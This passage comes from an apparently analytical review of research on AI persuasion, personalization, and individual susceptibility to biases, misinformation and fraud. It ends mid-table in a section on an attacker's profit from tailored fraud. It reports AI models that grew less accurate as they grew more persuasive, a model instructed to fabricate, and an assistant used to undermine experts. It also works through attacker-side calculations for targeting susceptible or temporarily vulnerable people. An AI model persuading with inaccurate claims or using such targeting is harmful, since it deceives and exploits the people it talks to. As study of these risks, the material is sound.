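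Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues report 11 estimates for different studies, models and methods, ranging from −0.2 to 0.94 points. The estimates vary no more than expected by chance, since Q, the measure of variation used for the multi-laboratory projects, is about 10, as it should be if all 11 estimate the same true value. The four estimates with a personalized reward model average 0.67 points and the other seven 0.36, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.25. So there is no good evidence that the more elaborate methods worked better than simply telling the model what the listener thinks.

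The table compares this gain with those from other changes in the same experiments.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using data about the listener | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.6 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a fixed text | 2.9 to 3.6 |
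| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

A persuader can make every change except the first without knowing anything about the listener in advance.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ little in which messages work on them. Suppose that personalizing means picking, for each person, the better of two approaches that are equally good on average. By the formula for the tailoring gain, a gain of 0.43 points then implies that one approach's advantage over the other varies between people with a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points.

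These experiments measure only the differences between people that the models managed to use, and people may also differ in ways that the models could not exploit. A model given a listener's age, party and opinion may still not be able to predict which argument would persuade her. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of the same data.

### Information as a recipe for everyone

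The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The plainest was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Storytelling made no difference. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, lowered the effect by 0.8 points compared with the plain instruction. Deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences and feelings, lowered it by 1.5 points. These two strategies depend most on the individual listener, and they were the least effective, at least when language models used them.

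The number of checkable claims seems to explain much of this. In the last of the three experiments, models made about 22 such claims per conversation under the information instruction and about two under deep canvassing. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was .77, but its interval is wide (.09 to .99) because there were only eight instructions.

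More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a persuader combining the best model, training, instruction and personalization would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, or almost seven per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

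False claims did not persuade better than true ones. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make things up, which raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and, if anything, made the model slightly less persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly, but even accidental errors can mislead listeners.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. In the experiments on opinions, every AI model used the same strategy of providing information. The table gives the effects on opinions in points.

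| Persuader | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. In a direct comparison, their improvement was about 1 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. The limits on the AI made far more difference. They cut its messages from 294 words, written almost instantly, to 55 words after a pause of about a minute and a half, and it then only tied with the coached debaters.

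The limits also reduced the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, while their feeling of being understood fell by 7 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

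This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. No condition varied only the number of claims, since shortening the AI's messages changed other things too. With the limited AI included in the analysis, humans were about 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, but that difference could be due to chance.

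Making many claims can also substitute for tailoring them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims persuade better: each claim may add a little, a long list may simply look like a strong case, or a listener may be more likely to come across the one argument that appeals to her. If the last reason is right, personalization might have little advantage even if people differ greatly in what persuades them. Suppose each claim convinces a random tenth of listeners. Twelve claims would then convince 72% of them, and 37 would convince 98%. The long message would combine personal exploits into a universal one, and the persuader would not need to know which claim would work on whom.

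This could explain why personal data add so little to a chatbot's effect, while matching videos to people increased the videos' effect by 70% in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues on single policies. A video presents a few arguments, and a viewer who dislikes them gets no others. It would also mean that the small gain from personalization is weaker evidence that people are alike than Hackenburg and colleagues take it to be.

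It is less certain that the information recipe works on most individuals. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans. That is a very large effect for one conversation, but slightly more than half of the opponents did not change sides. As with the replication projects, results can be equal across groups even if individuals within each group differ greatly.

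The approach also changed behavior. In another experiment, researchers gave listeners £1 and asked whether they would donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's only strategy was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The effects on opinions and donations mostly faded. Between five and ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

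Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These results come closer to showing an exploit than the shifts in opinion do, because people who accept a false claim as fact are mistaken whatever they think of the policy.

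### What the successful experiments compared

The best-known result in favor of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the debaters received basic demographic information about their opponents. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. The paper also expresses this as 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement after the debate, which is equivalent because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%.

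This headline result combines two differences, because the winner was an AI and also had personal data. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it. If the version without personal data had 50% higher odds than humans, for instance, personalization would raise the odds by only a further 21%. Even if only the personalized version beat humans by a statistically significant margin, the difference between the two versions could still be due to chance.

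Several other studies also lack an unpersonalized version of the same persuasive conversation for comparison. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted for two months. Other researchers often cite this as a success for personalization. But *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) points out that every persuasive conversation in the experiment was personalized, so nobody can tell how well a standard version would have worked. An experiment on charitable giving compared personalized conversations about donating with unpersonalized conversations about something else, so it could not separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of asking for money.

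A study of voters by Lin and colleagues, published alongside the 2025 experiments in Britain, shows how a control group can change the conclusion. In three experiments, a chatbot used the political preferences that participants had given it, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective persuasive strategy. In a fourth experiment, the researchers added a group that received no personalized answers and found no significant difference, according to Yazan and colleagues. The earlier analysis may have picked up differences between participants, since people who are open to the conversation give the chatbot more to respond to. Scientific American reports that the chatbots in this study were less persuasive when they did not use evidence, which is consistent with information being the more general method of persuasion.

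Some experiments with an unpersonalized comparison do find a benefit from personalization. In 2024, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages that matched people's personality or political ideology. People rated the matched messages as more persuasive than unmatched ones, and the matched messages also did better on outcomes such as how much people were willing to pay or donate. These results support personalization, but they concern short texts, which have room for only one or two appeals. The choice of appeal should therefore matter more than in a conversation with dozens of claims.

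However, short texts do not guarantee a benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts also used short political texts in their older experiment with GPT-4, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, and found no benefit.

### Messages written for the wrong person

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested donation appeals in the same way as Hackenburg and Margetts, with some messages tailored to attributes the reader did not have. In the first of their two experiments, 658 Americans each read six short posts for cancer charities and divided ten cents between themselves and the charities. Half the posts came from GPT-4.5 and half from students and graduates with training in behavioral science. Of the three posts from each source, one was generic, one was tailored to people like the reader, and one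 was tailored to people unlike the reader.

The writers worked from 24 profiles that combined age group, gender, politics and religion, so each "personalized" post was written for a type of person rather than an individual. A falsely personalized post went to someone who differed from the profile on every trait. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would get an appeal written for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman.

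In their first experiment, Caffier and colleagues found a penalty for false personalization. In the second, which had 642 participants and used paid lay writers instead of academically trained ones, they found a gain from personalization. In both, posts by the language model raised slightly more money than posts by humans.

The penalty shows that matching the message to the person has a real effect, and that a persuader can lose by getting the match wrong. Someone who infers profiles from unreliable data will send some people a message meant for somebody else, a risk that a generic message avoids. For example, compared with a generic post, a tailored post might raise donations by 2 cents when it reaches the right reader and lower them by 3 cents when it reaches the wrong one. The persuader would then gain on average only if more than 60% of the profiles were right.

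Comparing tailored posts with mismatched ones would overstate the gain from tailoring, as with the personality-matched advertisements. The mismatches here were also as extreme as the profiles allowed, whereas a typical error would get only one or two traits wrong.

### Which data, and which outcome

Researchers disagree about which personal data should help. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a trait works only if the trait matters to the person, so tailoring to personality or moral values should work better than tailoring to age or gender. For example, a man who never thinks of himself as middle-aged has no reason to prefer a message for middle-aged people. This may explain why some demographic tailoring fails, but it doesn't explain why tailoring helped only a little in the 2025 experiments in Britain. The models in those experiments had each participant's explanation of their opinion,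 which should reveal what they care about on the issue.

A chatbot may be able to learn more about people from reactions they don't report. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements at every turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

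Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, their opinions shifted 0.57 points more on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had the measurements (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them.

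These differences may not come from tailoring. When the model had the measurements, it also had instructions to infer the listener's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. Without the measurements, it had no such instructions. It also asked fewer questions with the measurements, when 68% of its replies contained a question mark, than without them, when 92% did. If people find a chatbot more convincing when it makes statements instead of asking questions, the same style might have worked on everyone. One way to test this would be to give the model another person's heartbeat, as Caffier and colleagues gave readers another person's appeal.

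The study also shows why ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measuring opinions. After participants learned about the sensors, the advantage in ratings fell from 1.42 to 0.33 points, but the researchers found no clear change in how the measurements affected opinions. The disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings. People may call a message persuasive because they enjoyed it or found it clever. Experiments that rely on such ratings can therefore overstate the effect of tailoring on judgment, or understate it if people resent being targeted.

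### How much a generic chatbot already tailors

A chatbot without personal data still reads what the listener writes. If she says she opposes a new housing policy because she is worried about her rent, even a "generic" model can address that worry in its next message. The gain of 0.43 points then measures only what having personal data before the conversation adds to whatever the model picks up during it. On this view, the experiments compare two tailored conversations and so understate the effect of tailoring.

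The comparison with fixed texts gives a rough idea of how much they could understate it. In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and conversation with the model had an effect 2.9 points larger. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these advantages as 41% and 52%, although their own estimates put the GPT-4o figure closer to 48%.

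If the whole advantage of conversation came from adapting to the listener, adding the 0.43 points from personal data would bring the total gain from tailoring to between 3.4 and 4 points, eight or nine times the published figure for personalization. Even then, a fixed text, the same for every reader, would account for almost two thirds of the effect.

The true share of adaptation is probably smaller, because conversations also last longer than texts, require the listener to write, and can contain more information. Information explains only part of the advantage. In that study, GPT-4o made about three checkable claims per conversation, averaged over all eight instructions. At 0.3 points per claim, this would explain less than 1 of the 2.9 points, even if the fixed message had contained no claims. That leaves about 2 points for adaptation, attention and everything else.

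Other results suggest that adapting to the listener is not the main reason AI is persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the AI limited to short, slow messages could respond to its listeners just as before, and its conversations had about as many turns, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Human persuaders can adapt too. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which adapt to the listener by design, made the language models less persuasive.

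The advantage of conversation had also nearly disappeared one month after the first British experiment, when the conversation with GPT-4o still had an effect of 3.2 points and the fixed message one of 3.0. The conversation had lost almost two thirds of its initial effect and the message only half. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a lasting advantage of 1 or 2 points, but the narrowing was statistically significant (p = 0.019). The immediate advantage would still help a fraudster who needs the victim to decide within the hour.

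*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by Argyle and colleagues, found no advantage for interactive conversation, but it was much smaller than the experiments that did. The comparison for GPT-4.5 in those experiments involved about 3,500 people and had a standard error of 0.54 points. With a tenth as many people, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and a study would miss a true advantage of 3 points more than half the time. The larger experiments, which found the advantage with two different models, are better evidence that it exists, though they don't show how much of it comes from adaptation.

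To measure adaptation directly, researchers could take a chatbot's replies to one listener and show them to another who started with the same opinion. If the second listener's opinion moved just as far, the replies' effect would not depend on tailoring, however personal they looked. Even if answering objections makes a chatbot more persuasive, the answers need not be very personal. If half of all opponents of a housing policy worry about rent, a persuader could prepare one good answer and use it thousands of times, or include it in a longer fixed text.

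### Advice that builds on personal data

Political persuasion starts from an opinion the listener already has, whereas people often ask chatbots for advice because they don't know what to think. Chatbots can also remember earlier conversations, which gives them more personal material than a short questionnaire would. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. For one group, the model received summaries of their earlier sessions. For another, it received a profile from a long survey about their life, personality and habits. For a control group, it started afresh each day.

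How close participants felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use and not with personalization. This fits the political experiments, where features common to every conversation mattered more than personal data. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the two kinds of personalization had different effects on disclosure and openness to advice. Akbulut and colleagues studied models intended to help, so the results don't show whether memory would make a dishonest adviser more effective. Disclosure would still matter to such an adviser, because it could use what a person reveals in one conversation in the next.

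Yazan and colleagues tested an AI adviser that argued against experts. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. After deciding whether to approve this budget, participants questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which told them that the experts were exaggerating the risks. The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone, but for half of the participants it explained the arguments by referring to their job, studies or hobbies. For half, it also added greetings, praise and emojis.

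The plain assistant lowered participants' confidence in the experts the most. Referring to people's backgrounds reduced the effect by about 7 points out of 100, and so did friendliness. When the assistant used both, the effect was 3.6 points smaller than the plain version's, a difference that could be due to chance. Tailoring may have weakened the effect because analogies to a person's hobby diluted the arguments. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words were not about the budget. The assistant also announced the tailoring openly, which may have made people suspicious.

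The experiment is therefore evidence that adding personal references to an argument doesn't make it more persuasive, but it leaves open whether choosing arguments that suit the person does. Yazan and colleagues cite other work in which AI explanations that addressed people's criteria for a decision made them more likely to agree in two of three tasks. For example, an adviser who wanted to mislead a homeowner might persuade her more by talking about her insurance than by comparing the flood barrier to tennis.

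Tailoring made no detectable difference to the decisions themselves. In each of the four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after talking with the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. One set of arguments thus reversed the decisions of most people who had sided with the experts, although neither side was right, because the city and its risks were fictional. Decisions did vary detectably with participants' traits. People who considered themselves more familiar with AI were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, and more agreeable people were less likely to.

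## Whether some people are easier to mislead in general

If the same people fell for every kind of trick, an attacker could find them once, with any simple test, and then use any method on them. An AI that learned to single out easily swayed users could do the same. The part of an effect that depends on the person would then be large compared with the part that depends on matching the method to the person. The evidence is correlational. Researchers give the same people several tests and check whether those who do badly on one also do badly on the others.

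### The search for a persuadable type

In the 1950s, psychologists were already looking for people who are easier to mislead in general. *An Overview of Persuasibility Research* (Janis and Hovland, 1959) defines a persuasibility factor as an attribute that varies within a population and is associated with consistent differences in how people respond to one or more kinds of persuasive message. This definition includes both a general susceptibility to persuasion and a susceptibility to one kind of appeal.

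The American psychologist William McGuire later pointed out that a message has to get through before it can persuade. The listener must first take it in (reception) and then accept it (yielding), so

chance of being moved = chance of reception × chance of yielding

A trait can make people more likely to take in a message but less likely to yield to it, or the reverse. Suppose an anxious listener takes in 30% of messages and yields to 90% of those, a self-assured listener takes in 90% and yields to 30% of those, and a third listener takes in 60% and yields to 60% of those. Messages then persuade the first two listeners 27% of the time and the third 36%.

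In a 1992 meta-analysis, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found this pattern for self-esteem, with people in the middle easier to influence than people at either end. For intelligence, people with lower scores were easier to influence than people with higher scores. The model also implies that the easiest target depends on the message. A complicated investment fraud works only on people who can follow it, while a crude one works only on people who don't see through it.

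Being easy to persuade differs from being easy to mislead. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, expect people with an open personality to welcome new information. Such people might respond to true messages as readily as to false ones.

### Batteries of judgment biases

Tests with a correct answer, or at least a consistent one, come closer to measuring error. To measure one person's bias, researchers have to show that person both versions of a problem. In a test of gain-loss framing, for example, the same participant answers the gain version and, after some other tasks, the loss version. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) covers 108 studies of this kind, with 58,808 participants and tasks for 41 biases.

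Keith Stanovich and Richard West began studying individual differences in cognitive biases in the 1990s. They found that performance on tasks that measure these biases is only moderately related to cognitive ability. The biases are only weakly related to each other. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) tested 157 French students on eight biases. The strongest of the 28 correlations was 0.22, and only six were statistically significant, including one that was negative. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations, produced two factors that accounted for only 22% of the variation.

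Some researchers do find a general factor. In 2007 Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published a battery of decision tasks that seemed to measure a common competence. People who did well on it reported fewer bad outcomes in daily life, such as renting a film and returning it unwatched. But according to Berthet and de Gardelle, a later study found no link between bias tasks and such outcomes, and the evidence for a general competence disappeared when researchers added four bias tasks to six from the 2007 battery. A general factor may therefore reflect the choice of tasks as much as differences between people. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave 1,279 people two parallel versions of a survey of 13 biases, and even these produced different patterns of factors.

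The best data come from *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020), which tested 845 members of a representative American panel for 17 biases, twice, three years apart. The median person showed 10 of the 17, and almost everyone showed several. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between two biases was 0.13. Within groups of related biases, such as three kinds of overconfidence, it was 0.25.

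People with better cognitive skills tended to show less bias, with an average correlation of −0.25, but they were more prone to loss aversion. Biases also varied more among the most educated people than between the most and the least educated. In the published version, Stango and Zinman reduce the biases, together with three standard measures of risk and time preferences, to four common factors. Two of these factors are strongly correlated with each other and with weaker cognitive skills, so there is a general tendency toward bias, but it covers only some of the biases they measured.

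### How noisy tests can hide a trait

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. Chance weakens the correlation between two tests:

observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

In Berthet's first study, the test of hindsight bias had a reliability of 0.45 and the test of sunk costs 0.35. Tests this unreliable shrink a correlation to about 0.40 of its true value (the square root of the product of their reliabilities), so a true correlation of 0.50 would have appeared as 0.20. The observed correlation was 0.04, or 0.10 after correcting for unreliability. But the correction also magnifies the sampling error. With 157 participants, the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5, so these tests could easily miss a substantial common weakness.

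Berthet improved three of the measures (framing, overconfidence and outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result) until their reliabilities reached 0.74 to 0.85. Among 104 new participants, the correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.10 to 0.08. Corrected for measurement error, they ranged from −0.13 to 0.10, with confidence intervals extending no higher than about a third. A strong general trait behind these three biases is therefore unlikely, although a weak one, of the size that Stango and Zinman found, would still fit.

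Some tests may be impossible to fix. Berthet's participants averaged 3.7 and 3.6 in two tests of the sunk cost fallacy, on a scale from 1 (the rational choice) to 6. Someone answering at random would average 3.5. The second test's reliability was 0.08, about what random answers would produce.

Low reliability can also be a sign that an exploit is universal. If a trick misled everyone by exactly the same amount, there would be no real differences between people to measure, so its reliability as a test of individuals would be zero. Researchers originally designed most of these tasks to produce large average effects, which favors tricks that affect people similarly.

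### What a weak correlation is worth to an attacker

If every trick varies equally between people, the average true correlation between tricks has a simple meaning in terms of the person part a and the match part g:

average r = variance of a / (variance of a + variance of g)

With an average correlation of 0.13, general susceptibility would account for 13% of the real differences between people, and the fit between person and trick for the other 87%. This is more favorable to personalized exploits than most of the persuasion experiments are. An attacker could in principle look for the bias each target is most prone to. This would be worthwhile only if the available tricks were about equally strong on average, and the attacker would first have to find out each target's weaknesses.

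Such a correlation is less useful to an attacker who instead wants a list of generally easy targets. Suppose he picks the tenth of the population most susceptible to one trick and then tries a different trick on them. If susceptibility is normally distributed, his success rate would be as follows.

| True correlation between the tricks | Second trick fools 50% of the population | Second trick fools 1% of the population |
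|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.13 | 59% | 1.7% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 2.6% |
| 0.50 | 84% | 5% |

The list is hardly worth the trouble for a trick that already works on half of all people. But most frauds rarely work, and for a trick like that even a correlation of 0.25 more than doubles the success rate. These figures assume that the attacker can measure the first weakness perfectly, so a noisy test would improve his success rate less.

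### Illusions and separate weaknesses

Visual illusions are a good test case because researchers can measure them more precisely than most biases. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026), 30 people adjusted shapes on a screen in 13 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer figure. Each person's repeated adjustments agreed well for 12 of the illusions, but susceptibility to one illusion usually correlated only weakly with susceptibility to another. The main exceptions were pairs of closely related illusions, such as two versions of the illusion in which a disk looks larger among small disks than among large ones.

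For most pairs of illusions, the correlation was well below the highest value that the reliabilities allowed, so noise was not the main reason the correlations were weak. With only 30 participants, each correlation has a standard error of almost 0.2, so the study could have missed modest correlations, but other studies have also found weak ones. *Consistently Inconsistent Perceptual Illusions in Nonhuman Primates* describes a study of 490 observers and 26 illusions. People differed widely, and better spatial ability was associated with stronger effects in some illusions and weaker effects in others.

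An input can mislead nearly everyone while people still differ lastingly in how much it misleads them, and those differences may not carry over to other inputs. Being strongly affected by the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, does not mean that someone is easily misled by visual illusions in general.

### Believing false headlines and believing everything

Tests with news headlines measure a kind of error that is closer to what a manipulator wants. They also show that a person can do badly in two ways. Suppose that Ann believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, while Ben believes 85% and 50%. Signal detection theory measures how well each of them tells the two apart:

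discrimination = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

Here z converts a share into units of the standard normal curve. Ann and Ben both score about 1.0, so they are about equally good at telling true from false, but Ben believes more of everything and therefore accepts many more lies. An attacker benefits when a person is bad at telling true from false or too ready to believe.

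*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. Participants were right 68% of the time. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking were better at telling true from false, as were older people and Democrats, while education made no clear difference. These differences between people may not all reflect lasting traits. Participants from one recruitment platform did better than those from another, perhaps because they took more care, and the gap was almost as large as the effect of analytical thinking. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it will seem easy to mislead on every test in it.

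In the same data, Democrats and Republicans both tended to believe headlines that suited their party, whether true or false. This match effect was somewhat stronger among analytical thinkers, who were also the best at telling true from false. Familiar headlines were also much more believable, though only six of the experiments measured this. An attacker can make a headline familiar by repeating it, without targeting a particular audience.

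In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, people sort 20 headlines into real and fake. The table shows how scores correlate with other measures in the American samples.

| Other measure | Correlation with the headline test |
|---|---|
| Judging claims about COVID-19 | 0.58 |
| Judging misleading social media posts | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Willingness to consider evidence against one's own views | 0.49 |
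| General belief in conspiracies | −0.38 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers (cognitive reflection) | 0.29 |
| A second set of misinformation items | 0.26 |
| Receptivity to pseudo-profound statements | −0.21 |

The last measure comes from Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, who in 2015 asked people to rate how profound they found grand-sounding but meaningless sentences. Measurement error alone does not explain its weak correlation with the headline test. If both tests had a reliability of 0.75, about the figure for the headlines in that sample, the true correlation would still be only −0.28. Openness, a trait that might make people welcome new information, had almost no correlation with the headline scores (0.02).

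The correlations are mostly higher when the tasks resemble each other, which suggests overlapping skills more than a single underlying trait. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) found that cognitive reflection, open-minded thinking, belief in conspiracies and receptivity to pseudo-profound statements all predicted how well people recognized the truth, but it did not establish whether these are four separate influences or facets of one. The best predictors of accepting false health claims in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) were belief in pseudoscience and belief in conspiracy theories. This is close to predicting belief in falsehoods from belief in other falsehoods, so it explains little about the cause.

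People can also score well on tests that count only the lies they accept by being more suspicious, without being better at telling true from false. In an experiment with the headline test, 421 people played a game that teaches the tricks of misinformation. Afterwards they spotted more fake headlines but recognized fewer real ones, and their overall ability to tell them apart did not clearly improve.

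### Scams, phishing and repeat victims

Few studies compare several kinds of deception in the same people. Sarno and Allan, in *Untangling the Web of Deceit*, had a representative sample judge emails, text messages, headlines, social media accounts and voicemails. People who struggled with one kind tended to struggle with the others, and cognitive reflection and digital literacy helped modestly. This is the most direct evidence for a general weakness, but all five tasks required telling genuine items from fake ones, and someone might be bad at that without being easy to frighten or flatter.

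Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024), in *ABSTRACT THOUGHT LEADS TO UNPARALLELED BEAUTY*, compared two less similar weaknesses. Among 92 people, mostly around 20 years old, those who found meaningless statements profound also found fraudulent investment pitches more appealing (correlation 0.27, 95% interval about 0.07 to 0.45). Nobody lost any money, and finding a pitch appealing is only the first step in being defrauded. *We will make you like our research*, which develops a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, distinguishes three stages of fraud, in which the victim finds the offer plausible, responds to it, and loses something. Different weaknesses may matter at each stage; for example, a trusting person who never answers strangers would score as susceptible but be quite safe.

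A separate measure comes from police interviewing, for which the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed a test in the 1980s. People hear a story and answer leading questions about it. The examiner then tells them that they have made mistakes and asks again. One score counts the leading questions they accept, which measures susceptibility to false information. Another counts the answers they change under criticism, which measures susceptibility to pressure. A single scale of gullibility would combine the two.

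Records of behavior avoid the problems of questionnaires, but they are hard to interpret. Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails often find that a few employees click repeatedly. Some would do so by chance alone. If 1,000 employees each had a 10% chance of clicking on each of ten emails, about 70 would click at least three times. Only an excess over that number suggests real differences between employees, and even those may come from their jobs, since someone who opens invoices all day has more reason to click. Repeated clicks on emails also don't show that the same person would fall for a scam phone call.

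Similarly, some people may be repeat victims of fraud because fraudsters approach them more often, not because they resist less. *We will make you like our research* describes one account of fraud in which the criminals end by repeating the scam on the same person. Asking victims about themselves afterwards doesn't show whether they were more gullible beforehand, because being defrauded may well lead people to rate themselves as more gullible. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* (2026) found that gullibility was associated with poor self-control and difficulty managing emotions among 409 confirmed victims, but it warns against treating this as a predictor of who becomes a victim.

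Older people seem harder to mislead on some measures and easier on others, so a single ranking of people can be misleading. Older participants were better at judging headlines in Sultan and colleagues' data. They were also less impressed by meaningless statements in an online study by Wood and colleagues, partly because they had larger vocabularies. But in *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, higher susceptibility on a five-item questionnaire was associated with greater age, lower literacy and lower cognitive function. These results are compatible, because experience helps people judge news, while cognitive decline late in life may make it harder to deal with a persistent caller. Sultan and colleagues also caution that older people who take online surveys are probably more comfortable using the internet than others their age.

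### Lasting traits and passing states

A list of people who are easy to mislead is useful only while they remain easy to mislead. In *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable*, Stango and Zinman measured 25 biases three years apart and found them moderately stable within individuals, and much more stable after correcting for measurement error. Scores on the 20-headline test correlated at 0.58 over eight to nine months. The test's reliability on a single occasion was 0.79, so by the attenuation formula the underlying ability correlated at about 0.73, which suggests it was largely but not completely stable.

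Some biases seem to vary more from day to day than others. Berthet and de Gardelle report a correlation between people's scores in two sessions of 0.78 for outcome bias and 0.45 for framing. Correcting for noise within a session raises these to almost 0.9 and somewhat under 0.6. Susceptibility to framing may therefore be partly a passing state, or people may remember the problems and answer differently the second time.

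*We will make you like our research* distinguishes between self-control that is weak as a lasting trait and self-control that is weak only for the moment. Grief, haste and debt could also make a person temporarily easier to mislead. A person who would normally check a caller's story may not do so on the day of a funeral, or when the rent is due and the caller offers a loan.

Temporary states can create repeat victims even if everyone is equally gullible in the long run. Suppose each person falls for 2% of fraudulent approaches in an ordinary month and 20% in one bad month a year. A fraudster who approaches people at random succeeds 3.5% of the time. Almost half of his victims will be in their bad month, so if he approaches his victims again within that month, he succeeds with nearly 11% of them. If he waits a year and the bad months fall at random, his success rate with them is back to 3.5%.

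If susceptibility is mainly a lasting trait, an attacker can test people once and come back whenever he likes. If it is mainly a temporary state, he needs recent information about their lives or a way to put them into that state himself, as the fake kidnapper does by demanding money before the parent has time to think.

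## What fraud and advertising show about the cost of tailoring

A fraudster who wants to target people having a bad month has to spend time or money finding them. Whether he sends everyone the same message or writes one for each person therefore depends on how much time and money tailoring takes, as well as on psychology. Evidence from fraud also has an advantage over most persuasion experiments, because someone who types her password into a fake login page has made a mistake whatever her opinions are.

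### The attacker's profit

Suppose that an attacker sends one message to N people. If a share p of them fall for it, each victim is worth v, and each person costs c to reach, then

profit = N × (p × v − c)

Tailoring raises the success rate from p to p′ and the cost per person from c to c′. It pays when

(p′ − p) × v > c′ − c

Suppose a fraud reaches 100,000 people, costs a tenth of a cent per person, and earns $500 per victim. Tailoring would double its success rate and would cost $4 per message if a person did it or 3 cents if a language model did.

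| Message | Success rate | Cost per person | Profit |
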